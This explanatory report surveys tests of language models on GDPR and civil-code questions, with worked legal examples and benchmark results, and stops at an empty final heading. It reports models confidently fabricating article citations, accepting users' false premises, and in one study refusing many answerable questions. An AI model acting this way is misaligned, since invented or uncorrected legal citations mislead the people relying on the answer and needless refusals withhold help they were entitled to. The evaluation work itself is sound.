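# How accurately language models answer legal questions about the GDPR and civil codes, and where they fail

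## What does it take to answer a legal question from a statute?

Language models are programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. People, including lawyers, now ask them legal questions, such as whether a firm may keep a former customer's address or when a landlord must return a deposit. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters report that adoption of such tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Researchers have tested the models' answers against the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which governs what organisations may do with information about people, and against the civil codes of countries such as Germany and Japan. In both cases the answer has to come from a written text, and a person or a program can go wrong at several steps between the text and the answer.

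### Civil codes and the layers of the GDPR

A civil code collects the rules of private law in one statute. The German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB) has been in force since 1900 and covers contracts, property, family and inheritance in about 2,400 sections, which lawyers cite with the sign "§". Prior and colleagues explain that a section typically sets out conditions and attaches a legal consequence to them. Under § 433, for example, when two people make a contract of sale, the seller must hand over the thing sold and make the buyer its owner, and the buyer must pay. A numbered unit of a law, such as a section of the BGB or an article of the GDPR, is called a provision.

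Countries that build their private law on a code belong to the civil-law tradition. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on German law, contrasts this tradition with the common law of England or the United States, where lawyers reason mainly by analogy to earlier judgments. A German lawyer starts from the provision and argues in a syllogism: whoever sells a thing must deliver it; Anna has sold her bicycle; so Anna must deliver the bicycle. Most of the work is in establishing the middle line, such as whether Anna sold the bicycle or lent it and, if she is sixteen, whether a parent consented, as § 107 requires. Subsumption means showing, element by element, whether the facts of a case meet the conditions of a rule, and German law students learn to write it out in a fixed four-part form. Judgments matter in civil-law countries too, chiefly as evidence of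 how courts read an unclear word.

The GDPR is newer and has more layers. It has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018. ISW Legal's online edition, *GDPR Recitals*, makes the usual distinction between the 99 articles, which contain the binding rules, and the recitals, a long numbered preamble that explains the intent behind them. Recitals create no duties of their own, but lawyers use them to interpret vague articles.

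Answering a question about the GDPR can require three kinds of material besides the regulation's own text. The first is the guidelines in which the European Data Protection Board explains how it reads the articles. They do not bind courts, but firms have reason to follow them because the Board's members include the heads of the national supervisory authorities, which enforce the GDPR in each member state and issue fines. The second is the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union. National courts refer questions of interpretation to the Court and must follow its answers. The third is national law, because the GDPR leaves member states what recital 10 calls a "margin of manoeuvre" to specify some rules and in places invites them to add others.

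### From the provision to the result

An answer from a statute takes roughly these steps:

1. Find the provisions that govern the question.
2. Read their conditions and their exceptions.
3. Settle the meaning of any words that the statute leaves vague.
4. Subsume the facts.
5. State the result.

Lawyers go back and forth between the facts and the rules, since a fact that looked irrelevant may turn out to trigger an exception. Three features of statutory drafting cause much of the difficulty, and one sentence in Article 33(1) of the GDPR has all of them. It requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to report a data breach, such as the theft of a laptop full of customer files, to the supervisory authority "competent in accordance with Article 55". This is a cross-reference, so the reader needs another provision to complete the rule. The sentence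 also contains an exception clause, which takes some cases out of a rule. The controller need not notify the authority if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Finally, the controller must act "without undue delay", an open term whose limits the statute leaves to judgement. The legislators added a limit of 72 hours, but it applies only "where feasible".

Cross-references are easy to follow when they give a section number. § 437 BGB, on the rights of a buyer who receives defective goods, consists largely of references to other sections, including §§ 439, 440, 441, 323 and 326. Prior and colleagues point out that references without a number are harder to follow. A section that mentions a "consumer" relies on the definition in § 13 without citing it, and a reader who does not know that § 13 exists will assume the everyday meaning without realizing that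 the word has a legal definition.

Statutes often state exceptions separately from the rule. Under § 122(1) BGB, a person who successfully withdraws from a declaration, for instance because of a mistake, owes compensation to the other party who relied on it. Subsection 2 removes this liability if the other party knew or should have known of the ground for withdrawal. Exceptions can also have exceptions. In its 2016 wording, Article 30(5) GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping records of their data processing, unless the processing is risky, is more than occasional, or includes sensitive data such as health records. A shop with twelve employees that runs a monthly payroll processes data more than occasionally, so it must keep records of that processing despite its size.

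When a statute uses open terms, a single word can decide a case. Under § 121 BGB, a person who wants to get out of a contract because of a mistake must act *unverzüglich*, "without undue delay". In ordinary German this is close to a synonym of *sofort*, "immediately", but if the law said *sofort*, a buyer who first took a few days to consult a lawyer would probably be too late.

### Must a hospital appoint a data protection officer?

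Suppose a private company runs a hospital in Germany that treats 15,000 patients a year and keeps their records in one electronic system. Must the company appoint a data protection officer, the person who advises an organisation on data protection, monitors its compliance and deals with the supervisory authority?

Article 37(1) GDPR requires a data protection officer in three cases. Point (a) covers public authorities and bodies, including a hospital that is a public body under national law. Point (b) covers organisations whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale. Point (c) covers those whose core activities consist of large-scale processing of special categories of data, which Article 9 defines and which include health data. The private hospital must be assessed under point (c).

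The 2016 English text of point (c) refers to special categories of data "and" data on criminal convictions. Read literally, it would require a hospital to appoint a data protection officer only if the hospital also processed criminal records on a large scale. In its *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016), the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the Board, saw no policy reason for applying both criteria together and told readers to read "and" as "or". The corrected English text now has "or", as the British government's online copy of the article, *Data protection officer*, shows.

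The next question is whether processing health records is one of the company's core activities. Recital 97 limits these to an organisation's primary activities and excludes ancillary data processing. The Article 29 Working Party counts a hospital's processing of health records as a core activity because the hospital cannot treat patients safely without them. The Working Party therefore rejected the argument, which the company might make, that its business is healing people and the records are office work, like the payroll.

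The case then depends on the meaning of "large scale", which the GDPR does not define. Recital 91 excludes an individual physician's processing of patient data from large-scale processing, but it concerns a different duty, the Article 35 impact assessment, in which an organisation must study the risks of certain kinds of processing before starting them. The Article 29 Working Party cautioned that the recital may not apply in exactly the same way to other duties, and that a "large grey zone" lies between the individual physician and the processing of a whole country's data. It recommended weighing the number of people concerned, the volume or range of data, the duration of the processing and its geographical extent, and it gave a hospital's routine processing of patient data as an example of large scale.

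Some authorities have tried to put a number on "large scale". According to the law firm Allen & Overy's note *Dutch data protection agency issues guidance on large scale data processing*, the Dutch authority set the threshold for certain healthcare providers at more than 10,000 patients a year on average, with their data in one information system. Other providers have to weigh factors much like the Working Party's. The Dutch figure does not bind a German authority, but it suggests where one regulator thought processing clearly became large scale.

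The next step is subsumption, which means applying the rule to the facts. Health records are a special category of data, and the hospital cannot do its work without them. Processing the records of 15,000 patients a year in one system is large-scale under the Working Party's factors and its own example. All the conditions of Article 37(1)(c) therefore hold, so the hospital must appoint an officer. A court could in principle read "large scale" more narrowly than the guidelines do, though it is hard to see on what ground it would do so for a hospital of this size.

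A German lawyer would also consider § 38 of the Federal Data Protection Act (Bundesdatenschutzgesetz, or BDSG), because Article 37(4) GDPR allows member states to add duties to appoint a data protection officer. Thomas Helbing's *Designation of the Data Protection Officer* examines Article 37(1) first and turns to § 38 only if Article 37(1) creates no duty. In the English wording in DSGVO-Portal's *Data protection officers of private bodies*, § 38 requires an officer where an organisation constantly employs, "as a rule", at least 20 persons who deal with automated data processing. The terms "constantly" and "as a rule" make even this numerical threshold imprecise. If the processing needs an impact assessment, an officer is required regardless of headcount.

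§ 38 changes nothing for the hospital, but it matters for, say, a dialysis practice whose 25 employees all work in the patient database every day. Whether the practice processes data on a "large scale" is debatable, but § 38 requires it to appoint a data protection officer either way, because it exceeds the threshold of 20 such employees. If it doesn't appoint one, it risks a fine.

The answer also depends on the date. *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on the German data-protection blog de lege data, describes an interior ministry draft of 27 November 2026 that would delete this additional duty from 1 January 2028. Only the GDPR's rules would then apply. The hospital would still need an officer, but whether the dialysis practice needed one would again depend on how "large scale" is interpreted.

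### How a language model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, then train it further to give useful replies. The model writes an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. This process does not by itself include looking up the statute.

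This partly explains why a model can state false law in perfect legal prose. Statutes and commentaries are formulaic, and their pattern (an article number, a duty, a condition, a proviso) appears so often in training data that a model reproduces it easily. The threshold in a particular section is a single fact, which may appear rarely or in conflicting versions. Article 37(1)(c) circulates with both "and" and "or", and since the ministry's draft, accounts of § 38 have circulated both with and without its duty. The wrong version reads as smoothly as the right one. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluency can also mask a missing subsumption in a written case solution.

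In closed-book use, a model answers from what it learned in training, with no legal text supplied. With retrieval, a program searches a body of legal text and adds the provisions it finds to the model's prompt. In the set-up that Prior and colleagues studied, software splits the BGB into pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, then fetches the sections whose numbers are closest to the question's.

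Retrieval handles only the first step of a legal answer, finding the relevant provisions, and it can fail. One question in the test collection concerns a tenant who gave up a flat in Frankfurt, moved to Berlin and could not get the deposit back after the landlord changed. The relevant provisions of the BGB are § 548, on limitation periods, and § 566a, on deposits when a rented property changes hands. The tenant's story shares few words with § 548, and a tenant is unlikely to ask about limitation periods. A search can also return a rule without its exception. Under § 112 BGB, a minor with permission to run a business may conclude the contracts that the business entails. The next sentence excepts contracts that need a family court's approval, but one method of splitting the statute into passages separated the two sentences. Even with the right text in the prompt, the model still has to interpret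 the open terms and decide whether the facts meet them.

### What accuracy measures

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the reference answers, which experts have checked. It depends on what the testers ask for and what they count as a match.

The simplest tests ask yes-or-no questions. If a test asks whether the German hospital must appoint a data protection officer, a model that answers "yes, because every private hospital is a public authority" gets the same score as one that works through Article 37(1)(c). If yes and no are equally common among the correct answers, random guessing gets half of them right on average.

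Other tests compare provision numbers. The testers list the provisions relevant to each question and check how many the system named or found. Prior and colleagues score their searches by recall, the share of the relevant provisions that a search returns. A model that correctly named Article 37 but concluded that the hospital needs no officer would lose no points. If the list contained only Article 37, a sound answer that relied on § 38 BDSG alone would lose points.

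A graded legal opinion comes closest to what a client wants, but its score is the hardest to interpret. Nagl and colleagues award up to 100 points across ten criteria, including the subsumption and the correctness of the result, and convert them to the German examination scale of 0 to 18. Fifty points are enough to pass, whereas guessing would score 50% on a balanced yes/no test. In their results, the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 81% of short yes/no questions correctly and passed 50% of the published exam cases, which are also harder. Graders also disagree with one another. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 people marked 15 beginners' law exams, and the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were on average 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale.

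## How well do models know what the GDPR says?

In closed-book use, a model has to recall a provision from its training before it can apply it. Linklaters' *ChatGPT* describes an early test of this. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the law firm asked it 50 questions on data protection and English contract law, and three of the firm's lawyers marked every answer out of five. One lawyer's marks averaged 3, and the other two lawyers' marks averaged just above 2. Linklaters' shorter account, *What if the business got its legal advice from a robot?*, gives an overall mark of 2.5 and calls the advice generally "poor".

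One question came from a person running a hospital who wanted to know whether it had to appoint a data protection officer. ChatGPT listed the criteria and said yes, because the hospital was a public authority and processed special categories of data on a large scale. The questioner had not said whether the hospital was public, but the second reason was enough. ChatGPT then said the hospital's chief information officer could take the role, which Linklaters counted as a serious error because that person would have a conflict of interest. In another answer, ChatGPT correctly cited section 155 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 as the source of the regulator's power to impose fines, but gave the cap as £17 million instead of £17.5 million. It also cited section 123 for the regulator's duty of confidentiality, but that duty is in section 132.

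Linklaters' later and harder test, *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, has 50 questions from ten areas of practice, of the kind a client would take to a specialist lawyer two years after qualification. Senior lawyers give up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. In October 2023 the best of four models, Google's Bard, scored 4.4 out of 10. In February 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0 and OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4, and both cited fewer fictitious or incorrect sources than the earlier models. These marks are not comparable with the 2.5 out of 5 from 2022, because the questions are harder and cover English law in general. They show progress between generations of models, but they do not measure how well any model knows the GDPR, and both 2025 models are now old.

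### Privacy certification exams

Exams for privacy professionals are closer to the subject. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten models on sample exams for four certificates from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose qualifications are common among data protection officers and privacy lawyers. The exams cover US privacy law, managing privacy programmes, privacy technology and AI governance. Each has 90 multiple-choice questions, except the AI governance exam, for which the researchers scored answers to 99 questions. The models had no access to reference materials.

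Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.1% over the four exam papers and GPT-5 averaged 91.3%. Meta's Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, averaged 65.3%. The IAPP keeps its scoring formula secret, but Witherspoon and colleagues treated roughly 83% as a safe pass. Eight of the ten models averaged more than that, so the best models would probably have earned the certificates.

None of the four papers focuses on European law, so it is unclear whether the models know the GDPR. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the leading models' training data must be rich in privacy laws "such as GDPR and CCPA" (the CCPA is California's consumer privacy act). Their prompt told the model to act as a certified US privacy professional and draw on "U.S. privacy laws (e.g., GDPR, CCPA, HIPAA)". Listing the GDPR as a US law may not have lowered the models' scores on questions about American law, but it would be a strange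 instruction in a test of the GDPR.

The multiple-choice format also inflates the models' scores. A candidate who cannot remember a rule may still recognise it among four options or rule out the other three, and random guessing earns 25%. People who ask a chatbot about data protection don't give it options to choose from. The sample papers, which the IAPP sells for practice, are also not identical to the real exams.

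On the US paper, the ten models averaged 65.7% on the 14 questions about state privacy laws, against 95.0% on workplace privacy. No model answered more than 11 of the 14 correctly. With so few questions, the gap could be partly chance, but it fits a recurring pattern in tests of other laws, where models do worse on statutes that are newer or less written about.

The IAPP has a European exam, the CIPP/E. IAPP's *CIPP/E Certification* lists the GDPR and mandatory data protection officers among its topics. According to IAPP's *Q3 2025 Annual Updates*, the syllabus now also includes the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on Article 6(1)(f), which permits some processing based on an organisation's legitimate interests. Witherspoon and colleagues named the CIPP/E as a possible next step, but no one appears to have published a test of language models on it.

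### Which article governs this?

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tests models on the GDPR directly, without answer options, and compares the results with those for the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. The Saudi law is more recent, has 43 articles and covers many of the same topics, including consent, breach notification and the transfer of data abroad. The test has 60 questions on each law, each in English and Arabic. For each law, 24 questions ask which article governs a matter, such as the erasure of personal data (Article 17 GDPR). Another 18 name an article and ask whether it governs a given matter, and half of these pairings are wrong. The remaining 18 are trap questions about rules that the law does not contain.

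In July 2026 Alrajeh put the questions to three models that are free to use: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The prompt allowed the models to answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure, so they didn't have to guess. A program compared each answer with the reference answer.

| Model | Answers collected | Right article, GDPR | Right article, Saudi law | All question types, GDPR | All question types, Saudi law |
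|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 100% | 13% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% | 91% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% | 93% | 46% |

The models almost always cited the right article for questions about the GDPR, but usually cited a wrong one for questions about the Saudi law. Between 60% and 77% of their answers to the direct Saudi questions contained fabricated citations, meaning references to provisions that do not exist or do not support the answer. Where the Saudi law did have an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common mistake was being off by one. The models also repeated some wrong citations, such as Article 13, on the duty to inform people about processing (12 times), and Article 7, on consent (10 times).

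Alrajeh expected the models to do worse in Arabic but found no clear difference between the languages. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher in Arabic than in English (64% against 55%), the other two scored higher in English, and the margins of error overlapped. Alrajeh attributes the difference in accuracy between the two laws to training data that contain a great deal about the GDPR and little about the Saudi law. That is plausible, but a comparison of two statutes cannot establish it, because the Saudi law is also newer and has already had a major amendment.

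Several limits apply to the near-perfect GDPR scores. The direct questions cover 24 matters and ask only for the article, not the paragraph or point. Some are obscure, such as the one on Article 27, which covers representatives of companies outside the EU, but none tests whether a model can distinguish Article 37(1)(b) from 37(1)(c), as a lawyer might need to. Daily quotas on the free services limited the collection to 372 of the 720 planned answers. The program asked the questions in random order, so the gaps should not favour either law, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer than 30 answers on the GDPR, perhaps a dozen of them to direct questions. Only one researcher checked the reference answers. Alrajeh tested free models because individuals and small firms tend to use them, which is a good reason, but the results do not show how the leading paid models of 2026 would do on the Saudi law.

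### False premises and traps

People often include a presumed answer in a legal question. For example, an employee who has read that Article 20 GDPR deals with data breaches might ask whether Article 20 requires the firm to report one. A useful answer points out that breach notification is in Article 33, and that Article 20 covers data portability, the right to take one's data to another provider.

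Alrajeh's models accepted the wrong article in 19.2% of 52 answers and rejected it in 63.5%; the other answers did neither. They confirmed a correct pairing only 57.7% of the time. At these rates, if a user is as likely to suggest a wrong article as a right one, about one "yes" in four would endorse a wrong citation. These figures pool the two laws, so the rate for the GDPR alone is probably lower.

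Other tests found similar weaknesses. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 51 questions on Islamic law with deliberately false premises, of which GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 accepted between 18% and 25%. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested systems with retrieval on false-premise questions about the GDPR and a civil code, and found that supplying the law did not remove the problem.

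The trap questions ask about rules that no article contains, so the correct response is to abstain. Some include an invented number, such as a fixed compensation of €500. Article 82 GDPR gives people a right to compensation but sets no amount, so a model that cites it for the €500 has chosen an article on the right topic for a rule it doesn't contain. Other traps present a limited duty as universal, such as a requirement that every controller have a data protection officer "without exception". The models abstained correctly in 89.3% of their answers to trap questions on the GDPR. On the Saudi law, they abstained correctly in half and fabricated a citation in 48.4%.

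Two of the Saudi traps depend on the structure of the legislation. The Saudi law leaves many deadlines to implementing regulations, a separate and subordinate set of rules. The 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach is in those regulations, so a question asking which article of the *law* contains it has no correct answer. The models named an article anyway in six of nine responses. Alrajeh also checked whether models copy article numbers from the GDPR, which has its own 72-hour limit in Article 33(1). In 15 answers about rights that have a well-known GDPR article and no Saudi counterpart, no model gave the GDPR's number.

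The same kind of gap exists between EU and national law. For example, Germany's threshold of 20 employees for a data protection officer is in § 38 BDSG, not in the GDPR.

The other trap asks what Article 32 of the Saudi law governs. A royal decree has repealed the article, so the correct answer is that it no longer governs anything, but two of four responses described a subject for it. With nine and four responses, the two traps provide too little data for a reliable rate. They do show that a model can retain a rule without retaining which legal instrument it came from or whether it is still in force, a problem that affects amended law everywhere.

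### Stated confidence as a warning sign

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a citation was fabricated. Alrajeh recorded this confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and 91.1% of the fabricated citations came with a confidence of 0.8 or more. The average was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers. A threshold high enough to exclude the fabrications would also have excluded most of the correct answers.

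This result comes almost entirely from the Saudi law, which accounts for 82 of the 90 fabrications. The eight on the GDPR are too few to show whether stated confidence predicts errors any better there. Which law a question was about predicted errors far better than the model's stated confidence did. The three models scored around 90% on one statute and under 50% on the other, but sounded almost equally certain when they were wrong.

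### Checking every cited article

Alrajeh proposes a program that looks up every cited article in the official text before the user sees the answer. Alrajeh argues that, at negligible cost, this would turn nearly all the fabrications in the test into warnings, "exactly as our automatic scorer does".

Comparing a program that monitors a chatbot with the scorer is misleading, because the scorer had a reference answer for each question and could mark Article 28 wrong where Article 29 was right. The program has only the chatbot's answer and the statute. It can check that Article 28 exists, but most of the models' wrong Saudi citations were to articles that exist, so this check would miss them.

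*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a catalogue of mistakes by legal AI systems, shows that some citation errors are harder to catch than others. One example cites Article 1300 of a civil code that has 1,260 articles, which a look-up catches at once. Another cites Article 1062 for joint marital debts, when that article governs joint marital property. A hurried reader could miss this error because the article's heading is so similar. In a third type, the article is right but the paragraph is wrong, so checking the article's number and heading doesn't reveal the error.

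Looking up whether a cited section exists is even less useful with recent models, at least the leading ones. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test based on Thai court decisions, checked the sections that 33 models cited from memory. All 6,157 sections cited by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 existed, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon invented 3 of the 3,995 it cited. Several small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, invented between 24% and 53%. Across all 33 models, about four in five of the invented citations named a law that is not in the Thai statute book.

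Looking up the cited sections would thus help users of the weakest models a great deal but would almost never flag an error for users of the strongest, even though those models still cite the wrong sections. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the sections that models cited from memory with those the court had relied on, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses a section or adds others. The best models scored about 0.6. Some of the added sections may be sound law that the court didn't need to mention, but much of the shortfall is probably real error that looking up section numbers would not find.

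A better version of Alrajeh's remedy would show the text of the cited article next to the answer. A user who asks about breach notification and sees that Article 20 is headed "Right to data portability" needs no legal training to spot the mismatch. A program could also run simple checks, such as searching for "72" in an article cited as setting a 72-hour limit. This would have exposed the Saudi deadline trap, where the law covers breach notification but doesn't state the number of hours. Subtler mismatches need a reader who understands both the question and the provision, which takes some effort, but much less than finding the provision from scratch. Checking citations also doesn't catch an answer that leaves out an article it should have cited.

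### From the number to the rule

Article numbers are among the easiest parts of the law for a model to remember. The GDPR has only 99 articles, and many privacy notices, guides and blog posts cite the important ones with a short description. Judgments are harder to remember. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every statute and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers and found that 14.8% of the statute mentions and 66.9% of the precedent mentions were false. In the closed-book tests in *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which concern court decisions, models also gave many plausible but wrong authorities.

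The difference matters for the GDPR because the Court of Justice has settled much of its meaning. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia, the IAPP's managing director for Europe, discussed a digest of EU privacy developments that generative AI had written at the end of 2024. Roccia assured readers that they had not missed a "Schrems IV" ruling. The Court had decided only two Schrems cases on transfers of personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

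A model that can name the right article may also be unable to reproduce its text. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 models the name of a German statute and a section or article number and asked for the exact wording. It used 100 provisions that recur in the solutions to public-law exam cases and 100 that German courts cite most often. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the official wording the answer reproduces in the right order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75 on the exam provisions and 90 on those the courts cite most. GPT-OSS-120B, which named the right GDPR article in 94% of Alrajeh's direct questions, scored 18 and 14.

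GPT-OSS-120B may well recite the GDPR better than German procedural law, and correct paraphrases also lose points on this measure. The low scores are still a reason for caution, because models that recited more accurately also tended to write better legal opinions (rank correlation 0.92). However, generally stronger models do better at both, and supplying the missing text improved the opinions only modestly.

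A model can link erasure to Article 17 and still misstate when the right applies. Article 17(1) gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, but Article 17(3) makes exceptions, including where the law requires the organisation to keep the data. Suppose a former customer demands that a shop delete all records of past purchases. If tax law requires the shop to keep its invoices, it may refuse to delete them, so an answer that cites Article 17 and says the shop must delete everything is wrong.

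The rule that decides a question may also be in a different article from the one the question brings to mind. In 2022, ChatGPT got the criteria for appointing the hospital's data protection officer right, but it proposed the chief information officer. It missed the rule in the next article, Article 38(6), which allows a data protection officer to have other duties only if they create no conflict of interests.

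## How well do models apply the GDPR to a situation?

Models usually cite the right article of the GDPR, but the article may leave most of the question unanswered. For example, one of the grounds for processing personal data, Article 6(1)(f) in its 2016 wording, allows an organisation to process data it needs for its own or someone else's legitimate interests, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override these. A model that knows this rule must still weigh these interests and rights against each other to decide a case.

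In 2018 the Dutch tennis association gave its members' contact details to two sponsors in return for payment. One sponsor sold sports goods and the other ran lotteries, and both wanted to advertise to the members. The association relied on Article 6(1)(f). To judge whether it could, a lawyer asks whether earning money from sponsors is a legitimate interest, and whether the association needed to hand over the data or could have asked the members first. If both answers favour the association, the lawyer weighs its interest against those of the members, taking account of:

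- how much the association, and tennis players generally, gain from the sponsorship
- what kind of data the association shared, since a postal address intrudes less than a mobile number
- what the sharing could lead to, such as unwanted calls or, for a few members, a gambling problem
- what members could reasonably expect when they joined, which recital 47 stresses
- whether some members are children, whom the article mentions specifically
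- what safeguards the association offered, such as an easy way to opt out

The GDPR does not specify how much weight each factor carries. One careful lawyer may conclude that the sports shop's advertising was lawful because members of a sports club expect to hear from its sponsors, a leaflet does little harm, and anyone can stop direct marketing by objecting under Article 21. Another may conclude that it was unlawful because people join a tennis club to play tennis and the association could easily have asked them. Both lawyers have found the right provision, read it correctly and used the same facts, but a test that accepts only one answer would mark one of them wrong.

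Most researchers who test how models apply the GDPR take the correct answers from an existing source, usually a data protection authority's decision. How much a high score means therefore depends on those decisions and on how the researchers turned them into questions.

### Permitted or prohibited?

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, February 2025) asked six models whether the GDPR prohibited a described event, permitted it or had nothing to do with it. All six models are now old. The GDPR set has 3,137 descriptions averaging 58 words. The 2,462 prohibited events come from case databases and lists of GDPR enforcement decisions, and the 675 permitted ones come from companies' privacy policies and generated text. The table shows the share of correct answers when the models answered directly, when they first wrote out a plan and followed it, and when a program retrieved provisions for them.

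| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step plan | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.0% | 65.7% | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.7% | 47.9% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.0% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3% | 90.3% | 76.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 90.1% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 72.3% | 68.0% | 43.4% |

A program that always answered "prohibited" would score 78.5%, because most of the events are violations. Mistral 7B's direct answers scored lower than that, and QwQ-32B's scored barely higher.

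The permitted and prohibited events also come from different kinds of text. An enforcement summary describes what a company did wrong, while a privacy policy describes the company's use of data in its own favourable words. A model could often tell permitted events from prohibited ones by tone, without applying any article of the GDPR.

The test setup may partly explain why DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o-mini did so much worse when they had to plan. Li and colleagues capped each answer at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and marked an answer wrong if their program could not read it. A model that reasons at length could reach the cap before it stated its choice. Planning itself does not seem to be harmful, since it helped QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 8B.

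Retrieval lowered accuracy for all three models that Li and colleagues tested with it. In this method, the model restated the event in legal terms, a program searched the regulation for matching words, and the model filtered the results. The models did best when the researchers instead gave them the provisions that applied, along with notes on who had sent which data to whom. The search had probably brought in provisions that did not fit the event, which easily mislead small models.

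Li and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the events, using four-option questions about who sent the data, who received them, whom they concerned and for what purpose. GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of the GDPR questions correctly when the wrong options were unrelated to the right one, but 76% when they were close in meaning. Telling similar options apart matters in law because the GDPR gives different duties to a controller and to a processor, a firm that handles data on the controller's behalf, and the two can look much alike in a short description.

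### Questions from British penalty notices

*MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from 15 full decisions of the UK Information Commissioner, the British data-protection regulator. The decisions average 60 pages and apply the UK GDPR, the version that Britain kept when it left the European Union. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, turned the Commissioner's findings into 647 yes/no questions and 303 questions with four options. Random guessing would get 42% right.

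The researchers wanted to know whether several models working together would do better than one. In their design, separate agents (models that each handle one part of a task) supply the legal rules, the facts, the link between rules and facts, and common-sense inferences. A search then selects the most relevant contributions, and a final model answers the question.

In its best set-up, Llama 3.1 8B answered 86.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 84.3%. DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, reached only 64.3%, although it had written the questions. Refusals explain only part of this shortfall, though Jing and colleagues attribute it to the model refusing to answer when it found the material insufficient. In one set-up it refused 22.3% of the questions and answered 24.0% correctly, so it must have answered more than half wrongly or unreadably.

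Jing and colleagues conclude that the extra agents help, and they did for many combinations of model and search method. But four of the five models scored best with plain passages of the decisions, without any agent's analysis. That gives a firm considering such a system a reason to start with a good search.

Some questions also give away the answer. One asks whether Birthlink, a charity, violated the GDPR by destroying records, some of which contained irreplaceable letters and photographs. The question includes the phrase "failing to ensure appropriate security of personal data". Article 5(1)(f) requires appropriate security, so the question already contains the legal conclusion. The hard part of the case was deciding, from the charity's procedures and what its staff knew, whether its security had been appropriate, and the model doesn't have to do this.

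Three people with some legal training checked 30 questions. On average they found that 92% matched the source text, but one of them found that only 80% did. All 15 decisions found an infringement, so the test has no real case in which the regulator investigated an organisation and cleared it.

### Listing everything the regulation requires

Firms often need a list of duties instead of a verdict. A programmer building a customer portal has to know everything the portal must do when someone asks for their data. *LLM-assisted Extraction of Regulatory Requirements* (Abualhaija, Ceci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could write such a list. Lawyers and software engineers at the University of Luxembourg first wrote 108 requirements by hand, 61 on the right of access (Article 15) and 47 on data portability (Article 20). They drew on the GDPR, guidelines, judgments and legal literature.

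Sources beyond the GDPR matter in practice. Article 20 covers data that a person "has provided to" an organisation. A programmer who reads only the article might export only what the user typed in, such as a name and address. The official guidelines also include data that a service observes, such as location, search history or the heartbeat that a wearable device records. The Luxembourg experts found another definition in the legal literature and considered both correct. They used the guidelines' definition because its source was more authoritative, and kept a reference to the other.

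The researchers then had GPT-4o write its own lists, with passages from the legal sources in its prompt. On access it produced 22 requirements, and a legal expert judged 14 correct, four partly correct (something was missing or unclear) and four wrong. On portability it produced 14, of which five were correct, seven partly correct and two wrong. The study's accuracy figures of 81.8% for access and 85.7% for portability include the partly correct requirements, which make up most of the portability figure.

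The larger problem was that GPT-4o's lists left out most of the requirements, matching only 16 of 61 on access and 8 of 47 on portability. Some of the missing requirements are good practice and not legally binding, but the lists also covered only about half of those that come from the GDPR itself (16 of 33 on access and 8 of 18 on portability). GPT-4o kept to Articles 15 and 20 and missed related duties elsewhere, such as those in Article 12, which normally gives an organisation one month to respond. It matched no requirements from the guidelines or judgments, even though the researchers had supplied passages from them.

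Abualhaija and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o sometimes overlooked exceptions. Programmers need to know the exception to the right of access in Article 15(4), under which a copy of someone's data must not harm the rights of others. A portal that lets an employee download every email mentioning them could expose colleagues' data. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer model would probably write a longer and better list. The test is still a good example for others to follow because it counts omissions, which a client is unlikely to notice.

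### Does the same question get the same answer?

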